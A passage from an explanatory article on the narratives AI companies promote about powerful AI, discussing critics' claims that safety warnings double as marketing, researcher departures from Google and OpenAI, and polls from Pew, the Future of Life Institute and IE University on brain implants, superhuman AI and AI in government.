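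Gebru and Torres answer that such warnings help the companies by making the product sound immensely powerful and by letting a company present itself as humanity's protector while it avoids blame for harm it has already done. Some warnings probably work this way, especially when the company gives up nothing by making them.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2040*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Both decisions are difficult to explain as marketing. But people can sincerely believe a story that their employer profits from, and Farrell suspects that founders find criticism harder to understand when their next round of funding depends on rejecting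 it.

AI companies also have influence because they control information, whether or not they are sincere about the story. Farrell points out that the leading laboratories have a near monopoly on data about what the newest systems can do. Outsiders who want to check the story must often rely on the companies promoting it. Farrell cites research finding that papers from Google DeepMind alone receive more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined.

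### What the public wants

Proponents of the story speak for humanity, but pollsters have only occasionally asked people what they think of its main proposals. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans about brain implants, the Future of Life Institute has asked them about superintelligence, and IE University in Spain has asked people in eleven countries about giving political power to AI.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
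|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | Would widespread use of brain chips that help people process information faster and more accurately be good for society? | Good idea 13%, bad idea 56%, not sure 31% |
| Pew, November 2021 | Would you want such a chip yourself? | Yes 20%, no 78% |
| Pew, November 2021 | Do you favour brain chips that help paralysed people to move? | In favour 77% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never 64%; fast and without regulation 5% |
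| IE University, 2021 | Should your country have fewer members of parliament and give their seats to an AI with access to your data? | In favour: Europeans 51%, Chinese 75%. Against: Americans 60% |

The table gives the questions in shortened form. In Pew's poll, most people supported implants for medical use but not for enhancement. That is a problem for a plan to keep humanity in control by connecting everyone to AI, because nearly four in five Americans did not want to be connected. However, Pew conducted the poll before Neuralink had implanted a device in anyone, and people often change their minds about a technology once their friends have it.

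The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its result warrants some caution, though the gap between 64 and 5 percent is too large for slanted wording to explain easily.

Only IE University's 2021 poll seems to show support for rule by AI. But the university asked about a proposal that would keep some human members and reduce the number of politicians, which many voters would like anyway. In 2019, when it asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions on running their country, only about a quarter were in favour. The 2021 poll also had only about 250 respondents per country, so each national figure could be off by about six points.

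*Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, surveyed a representative sample of British adults about all eight hopes and fears. Only two, the hopes that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life, drew more excitement than concern. Respondents also tended to feel they had no influence over how AI develops. Some blamed the power of companies and governments, and others said nobody can stop technology.
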